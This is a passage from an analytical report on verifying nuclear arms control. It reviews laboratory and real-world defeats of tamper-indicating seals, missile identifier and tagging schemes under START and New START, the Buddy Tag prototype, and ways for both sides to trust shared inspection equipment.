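| Chosen to reduce fan effect | Off | Off | 0% | 25% |
| Chosen to reduce fan effect | On | Off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Chosen to reduce fan effect | On | On | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the team had to accept either constant false alarms or missing three needles in four. The chosen setting removed most of this trade-off but still missed at least a fifth of the needles. A false alarm rate of 2.4 percent would also be far too high in practice, because a system that checked once a minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day. Many protected computers erase their secret data in response to an alarm.

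Both teams drilled the holes beforehand and kept the measuring equipment outside the case. A real intruder would have to cut into a running machine, which might disturb the signal more than the needle did. But Staat and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that a plastic probe carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect.

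## Laboratory attempts to defeat seals

The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, where Johnston and Garcia worked, began trying to defeat seals in the early 1990s. It published the times and costs of its attacks, along with countermeasures, but kept most of its methods private.

### The Los Alamos results

Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995), in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, defeated all 79 passive designs they examined, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, extended the work to 94 designs, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cable seals and only three electronic seals. They demonstrated 132 successful attacks, at least one on every design. A well-practiced person working alone needed between 3 seconds and 125 minutes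 for an attack, and 4.3 minutes on average. The equipment for an attack cost $56 on average and never more than $750. All of it was available to the public, and one person could carry it.

By 2002 the team had recorded 289 attacks on 198 seal designs. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco report in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones.

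The fullest figures come from two publications about 244 designs, Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, and Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*. The three totals must overlap, since 94 and 198 already add up to more than 244. For the fastest attack on each design, the team reported:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
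| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are higher than the medians because a few seals took much longer to defeat than the rest, though none lasted more than about 30 minutes. The earlier average of 4.3 minutes covers every attack, while the later average of 1.4 minutes covers only the fastest attack on each seal, so the drop does not show that the team was getting faster.

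More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. The linear correlation between price and defeat time was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in defeat time. Each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds on average, so a $100 seal would last about half a minute longer than one that cost almost nothing. Johnston suggests that electronic seals do no better because they have more parts to attack and because inspectors tend to trust the electronic reader even when the seal is visibly damaged.

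Of the 244 designs, 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. A year earlier, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, had counted "at least 20" in nuclear use. Johnston does not name the 46 or give separate defeat times for them. The median of 43 seconds covers all 244 designs, about half of which protect less critical things than nuclear material. Some of the 46 may belong to national systems that guard against theft, not to the IAEA. But Johnston says the team had not yet seen any seal, nuclear ones included, that required a sophisticated attack.

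### Four levels of defeat

Whether an attack succeeds depends on how hard the inspector looks. Johnston and Garcia therefore rate each defeat by the most thorough inspection that would still miss it:

- Type 1: the usual or recommended check for that seal.
- Type 2: an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal.
- Type 3: opening the seal and looking carefully at the inside and outside.
- Type 4: examination with state-of-the-art forensic techniques.

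About 15 percent of the 289 defeats, or roughly 43, were rated type 4. The rating means only that Johnston and Garcia could not identify a technology that would detect the attack. Nobody can prove that none ever will, and a new instrument could lower an attack's rating.

For the other 85 percent, some form of examination should reveal the tampering. This supports the IAEA's practice of opening metal caps in Vienna. The agency gives up some of that scrutiny with the field verifiable passive seal unless it removes a sample of these seals for laboratory examination.

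A laboratory examination that finds no tampering still leaves some doubt. The roughly 43 type 4 defeats could involve as many as 43 of the 198 designs, more than a fifth. A well-prepared state would also choose the best available attack on a seal, so the share of all attacks that a laboratory could detect is a poor guide to the chance of catching that state.

### Practice, blind trials and secrecy

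A time of 43 seconds covers only the last step of an attack, not obtaining samples, practicing or reaching the container. The team often needed much longer to become proficient at an attack than to think of it, and some attacks in the 1996 study required the manual skill of an average artist or craftsman.

These omissions would matter a great deal for a thief, but they matter less for a host state with years to practice and staff on site. In treaty verification, the time spent at the seal matters mainly because a camera may photograph the attacker. A 43-second attack fits easily between pictures taken five minutes apart, but a camera taking one picture a second would photograph the attacker about 43 times.

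A more serious weakness is the shortage of blind trials, in which inspectors examine a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which are which. Johnston and Garcia explain that sponsors rarely pay for rigorous blind trials. Most sponsors are content with a description of the attack, a demonstration or a look at some attacked seals. Presumably, then, many of the recorded defeats rest on the team's own judgment that an inspector would have missed the evidence.

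A good trial needs many seals to measure how often inspectors miss tampering. If inspectors caught all 30 attacked seals in a trial, their true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 percent. To show that it was below 1 percent, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. They would also need to examine untouched seals to measure how often they wrongly reject them.

The team ran two small trials of people's ability to spot tampering, neither on nuclear seals. At a conference in California, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to work out which food and drug packages an undergraduate had tampered with, and did no better than chance. In the other trial, volunteers compared genuine and counterfeit impressions of the kind of clay seal used in the ancient world. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they judged too many genuine impressions to be counterfeit, although the team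 had told them that counterfeits were a small minority.

The results are hard to check because outsiders cannot repeat an attack without knowing how it was done, though the team had good reason not to publish instructions. Similarly, when the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) published environmental tests of the Cobra seal, the metal cap and other candidates for Russia's Mayak fissile material store, it left out the results of a parallel vulnerability assessment at Los Alamos.

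Johnston and Garcia recommend publishing a summary without the sensitive details. It should state who the assessors were, whether they had a conflict of interest, how many attacks they tried and perfected, what inside information they used, and how much time and money each attack took. The Los Alamos publications provide some of this, mostly as averages over many designs. Johnston also discussed the team's work with a joint US-Russian working group on seals in Moscow, in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006).

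The assessors also had an interest in the outcome, since they were designing their own seals. Johnston regards an assessment that finds nothing wrong as worthless. Someone with that attitude will keep looking until an attack works, which is a good way to find weaknesses. But it makes a 100 percent defeat rate less informative, because a rate that is the same for every seal doesn't show which seals are better.

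Some of the biases, however, made seals look harder to defeat. Clients often gave the assessors a single sample and asked for it back undamaged, whereas a real adversary could practice on hundreds. The assessors also ran out of time and money. When clients did supply inspectors for a test, they often sent their best ones.

### Replies from arms control specialists

By 2010 part of the team had moved to Argonne National Laboratory, where Johnston and Warner (2010) wrote *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. They judged many seal programs to be largely "security theater", or security for show. Johnston (2014) repeated the criticism in a letter to *Physics Today*, writing that current tags and seals could not withstand resourceful hobbyists, let alone a nuclear state.

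Pierce Corden and David Hafemeister, whose article on nuclear proliferation and testing had prompted the letter, replied that a verification system cannot rely on tags and seals alone. They argued that several identifying signatures make a tag or seal more robust. They agreed that the field needed more research, but pointed out that some IAEA member states might not accept more complex devices and that the United States could not simply impose them.

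Jim Fuller, who had chaired a US advisory group on tagging in the early 1990s, was closer to Johnston's position. In a 2006 letter to *Physics and Society*, he wrote that most tags and seals are too easy to counterfeit, or to remove and replace. The exceptions among passive methods were the reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic fingerprint, both of which had satisfied US technical reviewers.

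Fuller also thought that the new generation of electronic seals, with built-in cryptographic keys, was the most resistant to tampering. The Los Alamos team found no such advantage. They may disagree partly because Fuller was describing what the newest designs could do, while Johnston was describing electronic seals as people built and used them at the time. Fuller's main complaint about electronic seals was that their batteries must be replaced every two or three years, which gives people an excuse to handle a device that is supposed to make handling unnecessary.

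In their reply, Corden and Hafemeister rightly object that the team attacked seals on their own, without the cameras, guards and other seals that might surround them in use. Those extra layers help only if the cheat does not control them. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge this gap in the experiments and call the interactions between layers of security extraordinarily difficult to analyze.

### Evidence from elections

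Elections raise a similar problem, because the officials who look after sealed ballots or voting machines may want one side to win. Elections have also given people outside the weapons laboratories a reason to test seals.

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, was an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's electronic voting machines. After he reported to the court that someone could tamper with the machines, the state added more seals. For the November 2008 election, it supplemented the existing plastic strap with three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a security screw cap, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*. Appel had read the Los Alamos work but had never tried to defeat a seal. He reports on the blog Freedom to Tinker that he defeated all of them after about a day of thinking and experimenting.

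This partly answers the objection about practiced attackers, since that day included the time spent learning to defeat the seals. It is weaker evidence about nuclear seals, because the New Jersey seals were ordinary commercial products and Appel judged the results without a blind trial.

The state's protocol for using the seals was no better than the hardware. Poll workers were supposed to write the number of each cartridge seal on an official report. A colleague of Appel's obtained dozens of these reports, and about half lacked the number, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. Without that record, officials cannot tell whether someone has replaced a seal. CTVotersCount, a Connecticut website on elections, counted six different arrangements of seals in New Jersey. Appel (2011) concludes in *Security Seals on Voting Machines* that the state's protocols were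 "not at all effective".

Appel also considers an attacker who breaks seals openly and does nothing else. The damage alone could cast doubt on an honest election. Similarly, an official who opposed a treaty could break a few seals, hoping to provoke an accusation.

Secrecy about seals' weaknesses is also a problem in elections. In *Why seals can't secure elections* (Princeton CITP, 2011), Appel argues that witnesses from the parties and the public must be able to learn how to detect tampering with the particular seals in use, and to debate how effective those seals are. He knew of no place that had tried this.

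A more recent case comes from the September 2024 council election in Vlasikha, a town near Moscow, where voting lasted three days. At the end of each of the first two days, officials sealed the paper ballots in numbered tamper-evident bags and locked them in a safe, with police stationed outside the room. At the count, the numbers on the bags matched the record and nobody raised an alarm.

Podlazov and Makarov (2024), in *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, later compared photographs and videos of the bags taken before and after storage. They found signs of tampering on 11 of the 18 bags, at seven of the nine polling stations. The two bags at another station looked untouched, and the images of the other five were missing or inconclusive.

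They then tested the order in which officials had read out the votes. Ballots from a box should come out fairly well mixed, so long runs of identical ballots suggest that someone added a batch. This test found fraud at the same seven stations and at the one where the pictures were inconclusive, but not at the station with the untouched bags.

Makarov sits on the town's election commission, and the Russian authorities dismissed the complaints, so neither side is neutral. But the statistical test does not depend on anyone's reading of the photographs, and the two agree, so the finding is hard to explain as a mistake. If the finding is correct, checking the numbers did not detect tampering with any of those bags, and the safe and the police guard did not prevent it. A host state would have similar control over its own guards.

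### Countermeasures

About 60 percent of the attacks in the 2006 study had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, according to Johnston and colleagues. Another 27 percent had countermeasures that were feasible but more difficult or expensive. Some involve a minor change to the seal. More often the remedy is a change in the use protocol:

- Give inspectors a genuine seal to compare with the one on the container.
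- Keep control of used seals, because their parts can help a counterfeiter.
- Teach inspectors which attacks are most likely, and let them practice on seals that someone has attacked.

The counterfeit clay seal impressions were 7.5 to 9.5 percent smaller than the originals, a difference that is easy to miss without an original for comparison. In Vlasikha, the photographs served the same purpose, but nobody compared them until after the count.

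The IAEA already follows some of this advice, since it checks both its metal caps and its new passive seals against earlier records. The Los Alamos figures may therefore overstate how easily a cheat could defeat the agency's seals. The newest designs also appeared long after the 2006 study. According to DSIAC, a US defense information center, the IAEA is still concerned that someone could bypass and repair its seals or counterfeit them.

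According to the countermeasure figures, about 13 percent of attacks have no practical remedy, and blocking nine attacks on a seal does not protect it from a tenth. The figures are also largely predictions. Johnston and Garcia warn that changing a seal or its protocol can introduce new weaknesses, and that users rarely commission a second assessment to check for them.

Johnston and Garcia describe security managers who are alarmed by an attack, relax when they hear that there is a simple remedy, and then do nothing. Johnston and colleagues found that users "almost never" made such improvements. Manufacturers have little incentive to help, because advertising a countermeasure also reveals the weakness. Both Los Alamos papers and the later Argonne paper favor more critical scrutiny of seals. Johnston and Warner want assessors to start while a device is still being designed, because it is usually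 too late to change the design once a seal is in production.

### Seals that erase a secret

Johnston and colleagues argue that conventional seals are fundamentally flawed because the evidence that one has been opened must survive until the next inspection. Before then, a cheat can hide or erase the evidence, or replace the seal with a counterfeit.

A proposed "anti-evidence" seal stores a secret when the inspector attaches it and immediately erases that secret if it detects an opening, whereas a conventional seal records the opening. At the next inspection, a missing or incorrect secret means that someone has opened the seal. Copying the hardware does not help a cheat who doesn't know the secret.

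A cheat who has to guess a two-byte secret gets one attempt, with a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of being right. With four bytes, the chance falls to about 1 in 4.3 billion.

One prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. It sits inside the container and has a light sensor and a secret key. Every minute it calculates a new two-letter code from the key and the time. When the sensor detects light, the seal erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time and that minute's code. An inspector who opens the container at 10:15 should see 10:15 and the correct code, which headquarters can check. If someone had already opened it last month, the display would show that earlier time. That person could reset the clock or install a copy, but could not calculate the right code for 10:15 without the key.

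The code has two letters, each with 13 possible values, so a random guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being correct. Other prototypes also gave a cheat a better chance of guessing correctly than 1 in 65,536, because they used short secrets that people could easily read or hear. The chance was 1 in 25 for a prototype with blinking lights and 1 in 135 for one that spoke a trucking company's slogan. A version that named three foods, each from a list of 256, reduced the chance to about 1 in 17 million.

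These seals can also show whether the inspector checked them. If headquarters does not reveal the correct code in advance, the inspector has to read the seal to report it. New Jersey's poll workers, by contrast, could leave a box blank. Johnston and colleagues think anti-evidence seals would be particularly useful where the host's staff attach the seal while the inspector watches.

EOSS already uses part of this idea when it erases its keys, but it logs openings of the fiber loop. A log is better where staff need frequent access, because a Time Trap records only the first opening before somebody has to reset it with a new key.

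The calculated odds apply only to a cheat who has to guess, not to one who gets in without triggering the sensor, interrupts the erasure or steals the secret from the inspectors' records. Johnston and colleagues also concede that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish battery failure from tampering. They rated the Time Trap's security as high, but called their ratings speculation because none of the prototypes was fully developed. They had also designed the seals they rated, an arrangement they criticize in other assessments.

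## Tagging missiles: what Washington and Moscow tried and what they accepted

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear forces to agreed limits. Satellites can count missile silos because silos don't move. But the Soviet Union had begun to deploy missiles on trucks and trains. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011) recalls that some analysts doubted the United States could count these mobile missiles well enough to verify a limit. Tags offered a way to check a limit without counting every missile.

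### One tag for each permitted weapon

Suppose inspectors find 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. They cannot add these figures, because some missiles may have moved between visits. Inspecting every base on the same day would give the true total, but it would also show where every missile was, which would help anyone planning a surprise attack.

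Fetter and Garwin (1989) argue for tags with this example in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*. The two sides make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons, and each permitted weapon gets one. Inspectors then no longer need to count all the weapons. If they find one weapon without a valid tag, the state has broken the limit, unless the tag fell off or failed.

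Inspectors can therefore check a random sample. If a share *f* of the weapons has no tag, each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a tagged weapon. The chance that *n* checks find at least one untagged weapon is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 50 checks, the chance of finding at least one untagged weapon is about 39 percent if 1 percent of the weapons are untagged, and 92 percent if 5 percent are. Inspectors would need about 300 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching a 1 percent violation. The size of the arsenal hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

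The formula assumes that every weapon is equally likely to be checked. If the host keeps all its surplus missiles at one of ten bases, inspectors who visit one base at random have only a 10 percent chance of finding any, even if they check every missile there. If the surplus is in a secret depot that inspectors never visit, *f* is zero everywhere they look and more checks will not help.

Fetter and Garwin accept that tags cannot reveal a hidden stockpile, but tags make it risky to bring a hidden missile into a declared base or repair shop. A country that cheated would need secret facilities for storage, maintenance and training, which cost money and increase the number of people who know about the violation.

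The benefit also depends on how hard the tags are to copy. In *Tags* (1990), Fetter and Garwin imagine a limit of 20,000 tanks spread over 50 sites. The host secretly adds 10 percent more and paints duplicate numbers on the extra tanks. If inspectors visited two sites a week and read a tenth of the numbers at each, they would have a 1.4 percent chance per week of seeing the same number twice. They would need about a year to have an even chance of catching the host. With tags that nobody could copy, a single inspection at one site would have a 98 percent chance of catching it.

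Fetter and Garwin also worry that, once missiles are tagged, other governments might treat an untagged weapon as the only acceptable proof of cheating. Inspectors would be unlikely ever to see one, because a host that knows they are about to find an untagged missile can invent a reason to delay or refuse the visit. The evidence would more often be a refused inspection or missiles leaving a base in a hurry.

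### The American tag program

Sandia began work on a tag for missile motors in the mid-1980s, under contract to the US Department of Energy. The initial version, the reflective particle tag, identifies an object by the random positions of crystals in glue. Fuller (2006) recalls in *US START TID Development Program* that Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, secretly defeated it in 1988 or 1989 on behalf of the military's Joint Staff.

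At around the same time, the tag became part of the negotiations. In June 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed speeding up talks on verification and raised the possibility of starting some measures before the treaty was finished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva*. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) reports that the US government demonstrated the reflective particle tag to the Soviet delegation that year. None of the American tags was ready for production.

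The defeat of the first tag led to a larger program, in which one laboratory developed each tag and another tried to defeat it. The designers assumed that a cheater would have an unlimited budget and no inspector would be present between visits. Fuller, who managed the program for the Department of Energy from 1990, says that it began with few if any formal criteria and that its target kept changing. Fetter and Garwin had warned in 1989 against spending much on hardware before deciding how the whole verification system would work. They thought a demonstration would cost about $10 million, but the government spent about $30 million over six years.

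Two methods passed the government's review in 1991 and 1992: an improved reflective particle tag and an ultrasonic tag, which identified a missile by echoes from inside its casing. Fuller says the Defense Department prepared both for deployment. Hill and colleagues, whose company tested the tags for the department, report that the ultrasonic tag rarely confused two different samples but too often failed to recognize the same sample, partly because the readings changed if the scanner was slightly out of position. The ultrasonic tag's own developers recommended shelving it. Hill and colleagues are probably the better source on the ultrasonic tag, since they wrote soon after the tests and Fuller wrote more than a decade later.

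The reflective particle tag was much closer to use. Hill and colleagues judged the ten existing sets of reading equipment suitable for the field, with minor changes to eight of them. The department put the equipment into storage.

### Why START used serial numbers

When the two governments signed START on July 31, 1991, they agreed on identifiers that the host would supply and apply itself. Fuller does not know why they chose these over the American tags. He thinks it plausible that one or both governments found the American tags too complicated or too intrusive, and also plausible that Washington gave them up for political convenience. His account is that of an American engineer and gives no direct evidence of Moscow's reasons.

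Safety is one possible reason. A missile's owner would want to know that neither a foreign adhesive nor the process of attaching the tag could damage the motor casing. But both governments agreed to put numbers on the motors of new missiles, so any objection must have concerned the other side's materials and equipment rather than the marking itself.

Fears of espionage fit the outcome better, though not all of them apply. Fetter and Garwin warned that a tag could act as a beacon for incoming weapons or let the other side follow individual missiles from base to base. The American reflective particle tag has no transmitter to act as a beacon, and a serial number also lets inspectors follow a missile. The main difference is that foreign inspectors would have had to bring a camera right up to the missile to read the tag, while they could read a serial number from some distance away.

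The cost of the tags themselves is a weak explanation. START allowed each side at most 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles and 250 mobile missiles in reserve, so neither side could have more than 1,350 mobile missiles. Fetter and Garwin used a deliberately high figure of $15,000 per tag for tanks. At that price, tagging every mobile missile on one side would have cost about $20 million, less than the United States had already spent on development. Training inspectors and maintaining the readers would have added to the cost.

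Time probably mattered more. The improved reflective particle tag had its operational test in April 1992, nine months after the signing. It could still have been finished before START took effect in December 1994, but the negotiators needed procedures they could write into the treaty in 1991. Serial numbers required no new technology and no foreign equipment near a missile. Intrusiveness and haste together are therefore the most likely explanation, but the record is inconclusive.

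### Identifiers under START and New START

START's rules, in the US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, define a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number that the inspected side applies "using its own technology". Only mobile intercontinental missiles needed one. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* extended the requirement to all intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles and to heavy bombers, but the treaty dropped some of the checks on mobile missiles.

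| | START, signed in 1991 | New START, in force from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with identifiers | Mobile intercontinental missiles | All intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers |
| Position on a missile in a launch canister | Canister only for existing missiles; canister and first stage for new ones | First stage, with the same number on the canister |
| Who applied the number | The host | The host |
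| Inspections after missiles returned from a dispersal exercise | Yes | No |
| Permanent monitors at the Russian plant that made mobile missiles | Yes | No, but Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left |

Under both treaties, the host's escort chose where the inspectors stood to read a number. START required the escort to choose a place that allowed an accurate reading, and if a number was out of sight, the host had to copy it onto a visible part of the missile or canister. During a New START visit to a base with deployed weapons, inspectors could read the numbers on all the missiles in storage there, but they could read the number on a deployed missile only if they had selected that missile for a warhead count.

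A painted number is easy to copy, so these identifiers were useful mainly because each side could check them against the other's data. Under START, the two governments listed the numbers in a shared database and had to report changes within five days. They also reported movements; the host, for example, had to give at least 24 hours' notice before a deployed mobile missile left its base for another site, and report its arrival within 48 hours. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists notices of identifier numbers as non-releasable, so the public could not make this comparison.

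The host could paint missile 4417's number on a second, illegal missile. If the copy were at another base, the number would not match the database. If it were at the same base, inspectors might see both missiles, so the host would have to hide the copy and bring it in only when the original was away. START's movement notices and its inspections after exercises made such a swap riskier, because inspectors could check whether the returning missiles belonged to that base.

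Under the rules for older missiles, only the canister had a number, so an inspector who read it knew which canister it was but not which missile was inside. Fetter and Garwin had warned that a host could use a tagged but unsealed canister to bring undeclared missiles into declared facilities. For new missiles, START linked the canister's number to the motor's, but inspectors could read the motor's number only if it was visible without opening the canister or if the host took the missile out to destroy it.

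According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration had agreed to end permanent monitoring at the missile plant in Votkinsk, and Russia refused to restore it. More broadly, Woolf says the rules were simpler because the United States, after counting Russian missiles for 15 years, was much less worried that Russia had hidden some before START began. Both governments also wanted inspections to cost less and interfere less with military operations.

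### What remains after suspension and expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications, although it said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By August no dialogue was under way, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which says that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's key provisions, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*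 (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement still had not begun in late September. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on a shared aim of reducing nuclear risks, but not on a replacement treaty, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

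Neither the United States nor Russia now has a treaty right to read the identification numbers on the other's missiles or to receive the numbers of new ones. The marks are presumably still on the older missiles, and each government has the lists it received before the exchange stopped, but those lists become less useful as each side moves, retires and builds missiles. Satellites can still photograph missiles in the open, but New START's ban on concealing them from satellites has also expired.

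### The Buddy Tag

A future treaty might limit warheads as well as missiles. Warheads are smaller and more secret, and their owners are even less likely to let foreigners attach anything to them. In the early 1990s Sandia proposed the Buddy Tag, which stays near the weapon instead of on it. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) describes how Sandia and Princeton University revived the idea and built a prototype.

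The inspecting side gives the host one tag for each declared warhead. The host keeps the tags near the warheads, and when it moves a warhead to another site, it sends a tag along. Any tag can accompany any warhead, so the tags do not reveal where a particular warhead has been.

Inspectors check the limit by counting warheads at short notice. When they name a site, traffic in and out stops and the host switches on the tags there. The inspectors arrive a day or two later and check that each tag is genuine and has not moved since it was switched on. They count the warheads by eye, without touching them. If there are more warheads than tags, the host has broken the limit.

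*A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a host that declares 50 warheads at two sites but has 60. It has only 50 tags, so at least one site must have fewer tags than warheads, and the host cannot bring in tags from the other site once the inspectors have chosen which site to visit. An honest host also benefits, because if inspectors come across warheads at an unexpected third site, perhaps there for maintenance, the tags beside them show that they belong to the permitted total.

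But the host could match every warhead with a tag at one site and keep all ten surplus warheads at the other. Inspectors who visited one site at random would then have an even chance of missing the violation.

### Detecting whether a tag has moved

The prototype has to report any movement over one meter and ignore any under 75 centimeters. DeLand and colleagues call these limits arbitrary, since nobody had analyzed the sites where the tags might be used under a treaty. The motion sensor contains three accelerometers, three gyroscopes and three tilt sensors. A yellow light means the tag has not moved but has not yet run for the required time. Green means it has passed, and red means it has moved.

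The tag's computer calculates distance from the accelerometers' readings. In a time *t*, a steady acceleration *a* moves an object from rest by ½*at*², so even a tiny measurement error produces a large false distance over time. The smallest change the sensor can register is about two millionths of the acceleration due to gravity. An uncorrected error of that size would look like a move of one meter after about five minutes and more than 70 kilometers after a day.

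In the method Glaser and colleagues describe, the software treats the tag as stationary until the acceleration passes a threshold, and only then starts to calculate distance. This prevents small errors from building up, but a host might try to move the tag too gently to pass the threshold. In principle, a perfectly smooth 10-kilometer journey lasting 24 hours needs an acceleration of only about half a millionth of gravity, which is less than the sensor can register. No real truck drives that smoothly, so in practice the tag has to detect the jolts and tilts of a journey and distinguish them from ordinary vibration in a building.

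The team demonstrates the method with a sample recording in which the software picks out a movement from background noise. DeLand and colleagues give no rates for missed movements or false alarms, and they write that they need more testing to understand the tag's performance.

Sandia asked three specialists to review the design. One pointed out that a host could move a tag a little, turn it around and move it further in the same direction, so that the two distances appeared to cancel out. The tag must therefore also measure rotation. Another suggestion was a satellite navigation receiver costing less than $20. Its accuracy of a few meters would be enough to reveal a tag from another site many kilometers away. But a host could block or imitate the signals, and a receiver may not work in a bunker.

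Leaving the tags off between inspections saves power but gives the host time to cheat before switching them on. If the host had an hour, a truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could bring tags from a site 60 kilometers away. The prototype's batteries last a little over 24 hours, which may not cover a notice period of up to 48 hours.

The most frequent criticism of the Buddy Tag is that the host could replace real warheads with mock-ups. Inspectors would still find one tag for each apparent warhead, while the real ones were elsewhere. DeLand and colleagues reply that the missing warheads would then have no tags, so the host would have to keep them away from every site inspectors might visit. Sealing the containers or measuring radiation from a random sample would give stronger assurance, but would bring back some of the intrusion the tag is supposed to avoid.

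The count also fails if the host can remove surplus warheads before the inspectors arrive. Someone has to watch the site's perimeter during the notice period, which is harder with warheads than with missiles because warheads fit into ordinary vehicles. The project did not study how to monitor the perimeter.

Price is another obstacle. The motion sensor cost $8,600 in 2016 and the aluminum enclosure about as much, so 5,000 tags would cost around $86 million before any savings from mass production. The enclosure also has to keep the host from altering the sensor, and its identifier has to prevent counterfeiting. DeLand and colleagues planned further testing and design improvements before having specialists try to defeat the tag.

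## Joint trials of equipment that both sides must trust

Inspectors can read a number painted on a missile without instruments, but to check that a closed container holds plutonium from a weapon, they need a radiation detector and usually a computer. Both states have to trust the same equipment. The inspector fears that a hidden switch could make it show a green light for a fake, while the host fears that a hidden transmitter, or a memory chip taken out of the building, could reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

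Either side could alter the machine while searching it, so whoever last has it in private has the advantage. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the host's certification as "a prime opportunity for tampering". If the inspector then takes the machine away to authenticate it, the host cannot be sure that it is unchanged since certification.

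### Who should build it

| Builder | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The host knows its own safety and secrecy rules, so certification is easy. | The inspector has to look for a hidden switch in a machine that the other side made. |
| Inspector | The inspector knows what was in the machine when it left home. | The host has to search it for transmitters and could alter it during the search. |
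| Both together | Both sides know the design and agree on what the machine should do. | Somebody still has to make, ship and store the finished units. |
| Third party | Neither side controls the factory. | Both have to trust the supplier, which either might bribe or infiltrate. |

The host may end up supplying the equipment even after a joint design, because a nuclear site has safety, health and security rules that apply whatever a treaty requires (Luke 2010, *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*). Joint design still helps, because an inspector who sees only a colored light has little other basis for trusting the equipment. The IAEA avoids part of the problem by buying its own equipment. Buying common parts on the open market also helps, since the seller cannot know which transistor will end up in a treaty instrument. This works less well for AI chips, which few companies supply.

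### Choosing units at random

If the builder supplies ten identical units, the other side can pick one at random for use and three others to take apart. Those three will never go near a weapon, so examiners can cut them open and keep the pieces.

If the builder altered five of the ten units, the chance that all three dismantled units are clean is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or about 8 percent, so the examiners have about a 92 percent chance of finding an altered one. If the builder altered only one, their chance of finding it falls to 30 percent, but that unit had only a 10 percent chance of being the one in use.

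| Units altered | Examiners find one | Altered unit goes into use and examiners find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 0% |

A cheat does best by altering two units, and even then is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed.

These figures assume that examiners recognize an alteration when they see one. Random selection cannot reveal extra circuitry too small to see, or a weakness that all ten units share and that looks like part of the design. It cannot reveal changes made after the draw, so both sides have to guard or seal the chosen unit until they use it. It also cannot prevent tricks outside the machine, such as hiding a radiation source behind a wall.

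Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, suggest a stricter version in which the inspector supplies *n* units and the host destroys all but two. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten units. That is the chance that both altered units survive if the inspector altered exactly two. If one altered unit is enough to cheat, the formula is too optimistic, because a single altered unit would survive with probability 2/*n*, or 20 percent for ten units.

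### New START's neutron detectors

The neutron detectors used under New START went through a real treaty's approval process, and inspectors used them to confirm that objects the host declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, Sandia designed the first generation in the late 1980s for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, where they helped inspectors tell banned missiles from permitted ones. Decades later, the team had to call retired suppliers to ask for spare parts.

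Sandia's replacement weighed 120 pounds per set, down from about 200. The laboratory ran about 1,000 tests, and US inspectors rolled a detector in its case down a steep hill and found that it still measured accurately. Sandia made fewer than 24 sets. Russia inspected the new equipment for 30 days before the two sides approved it.

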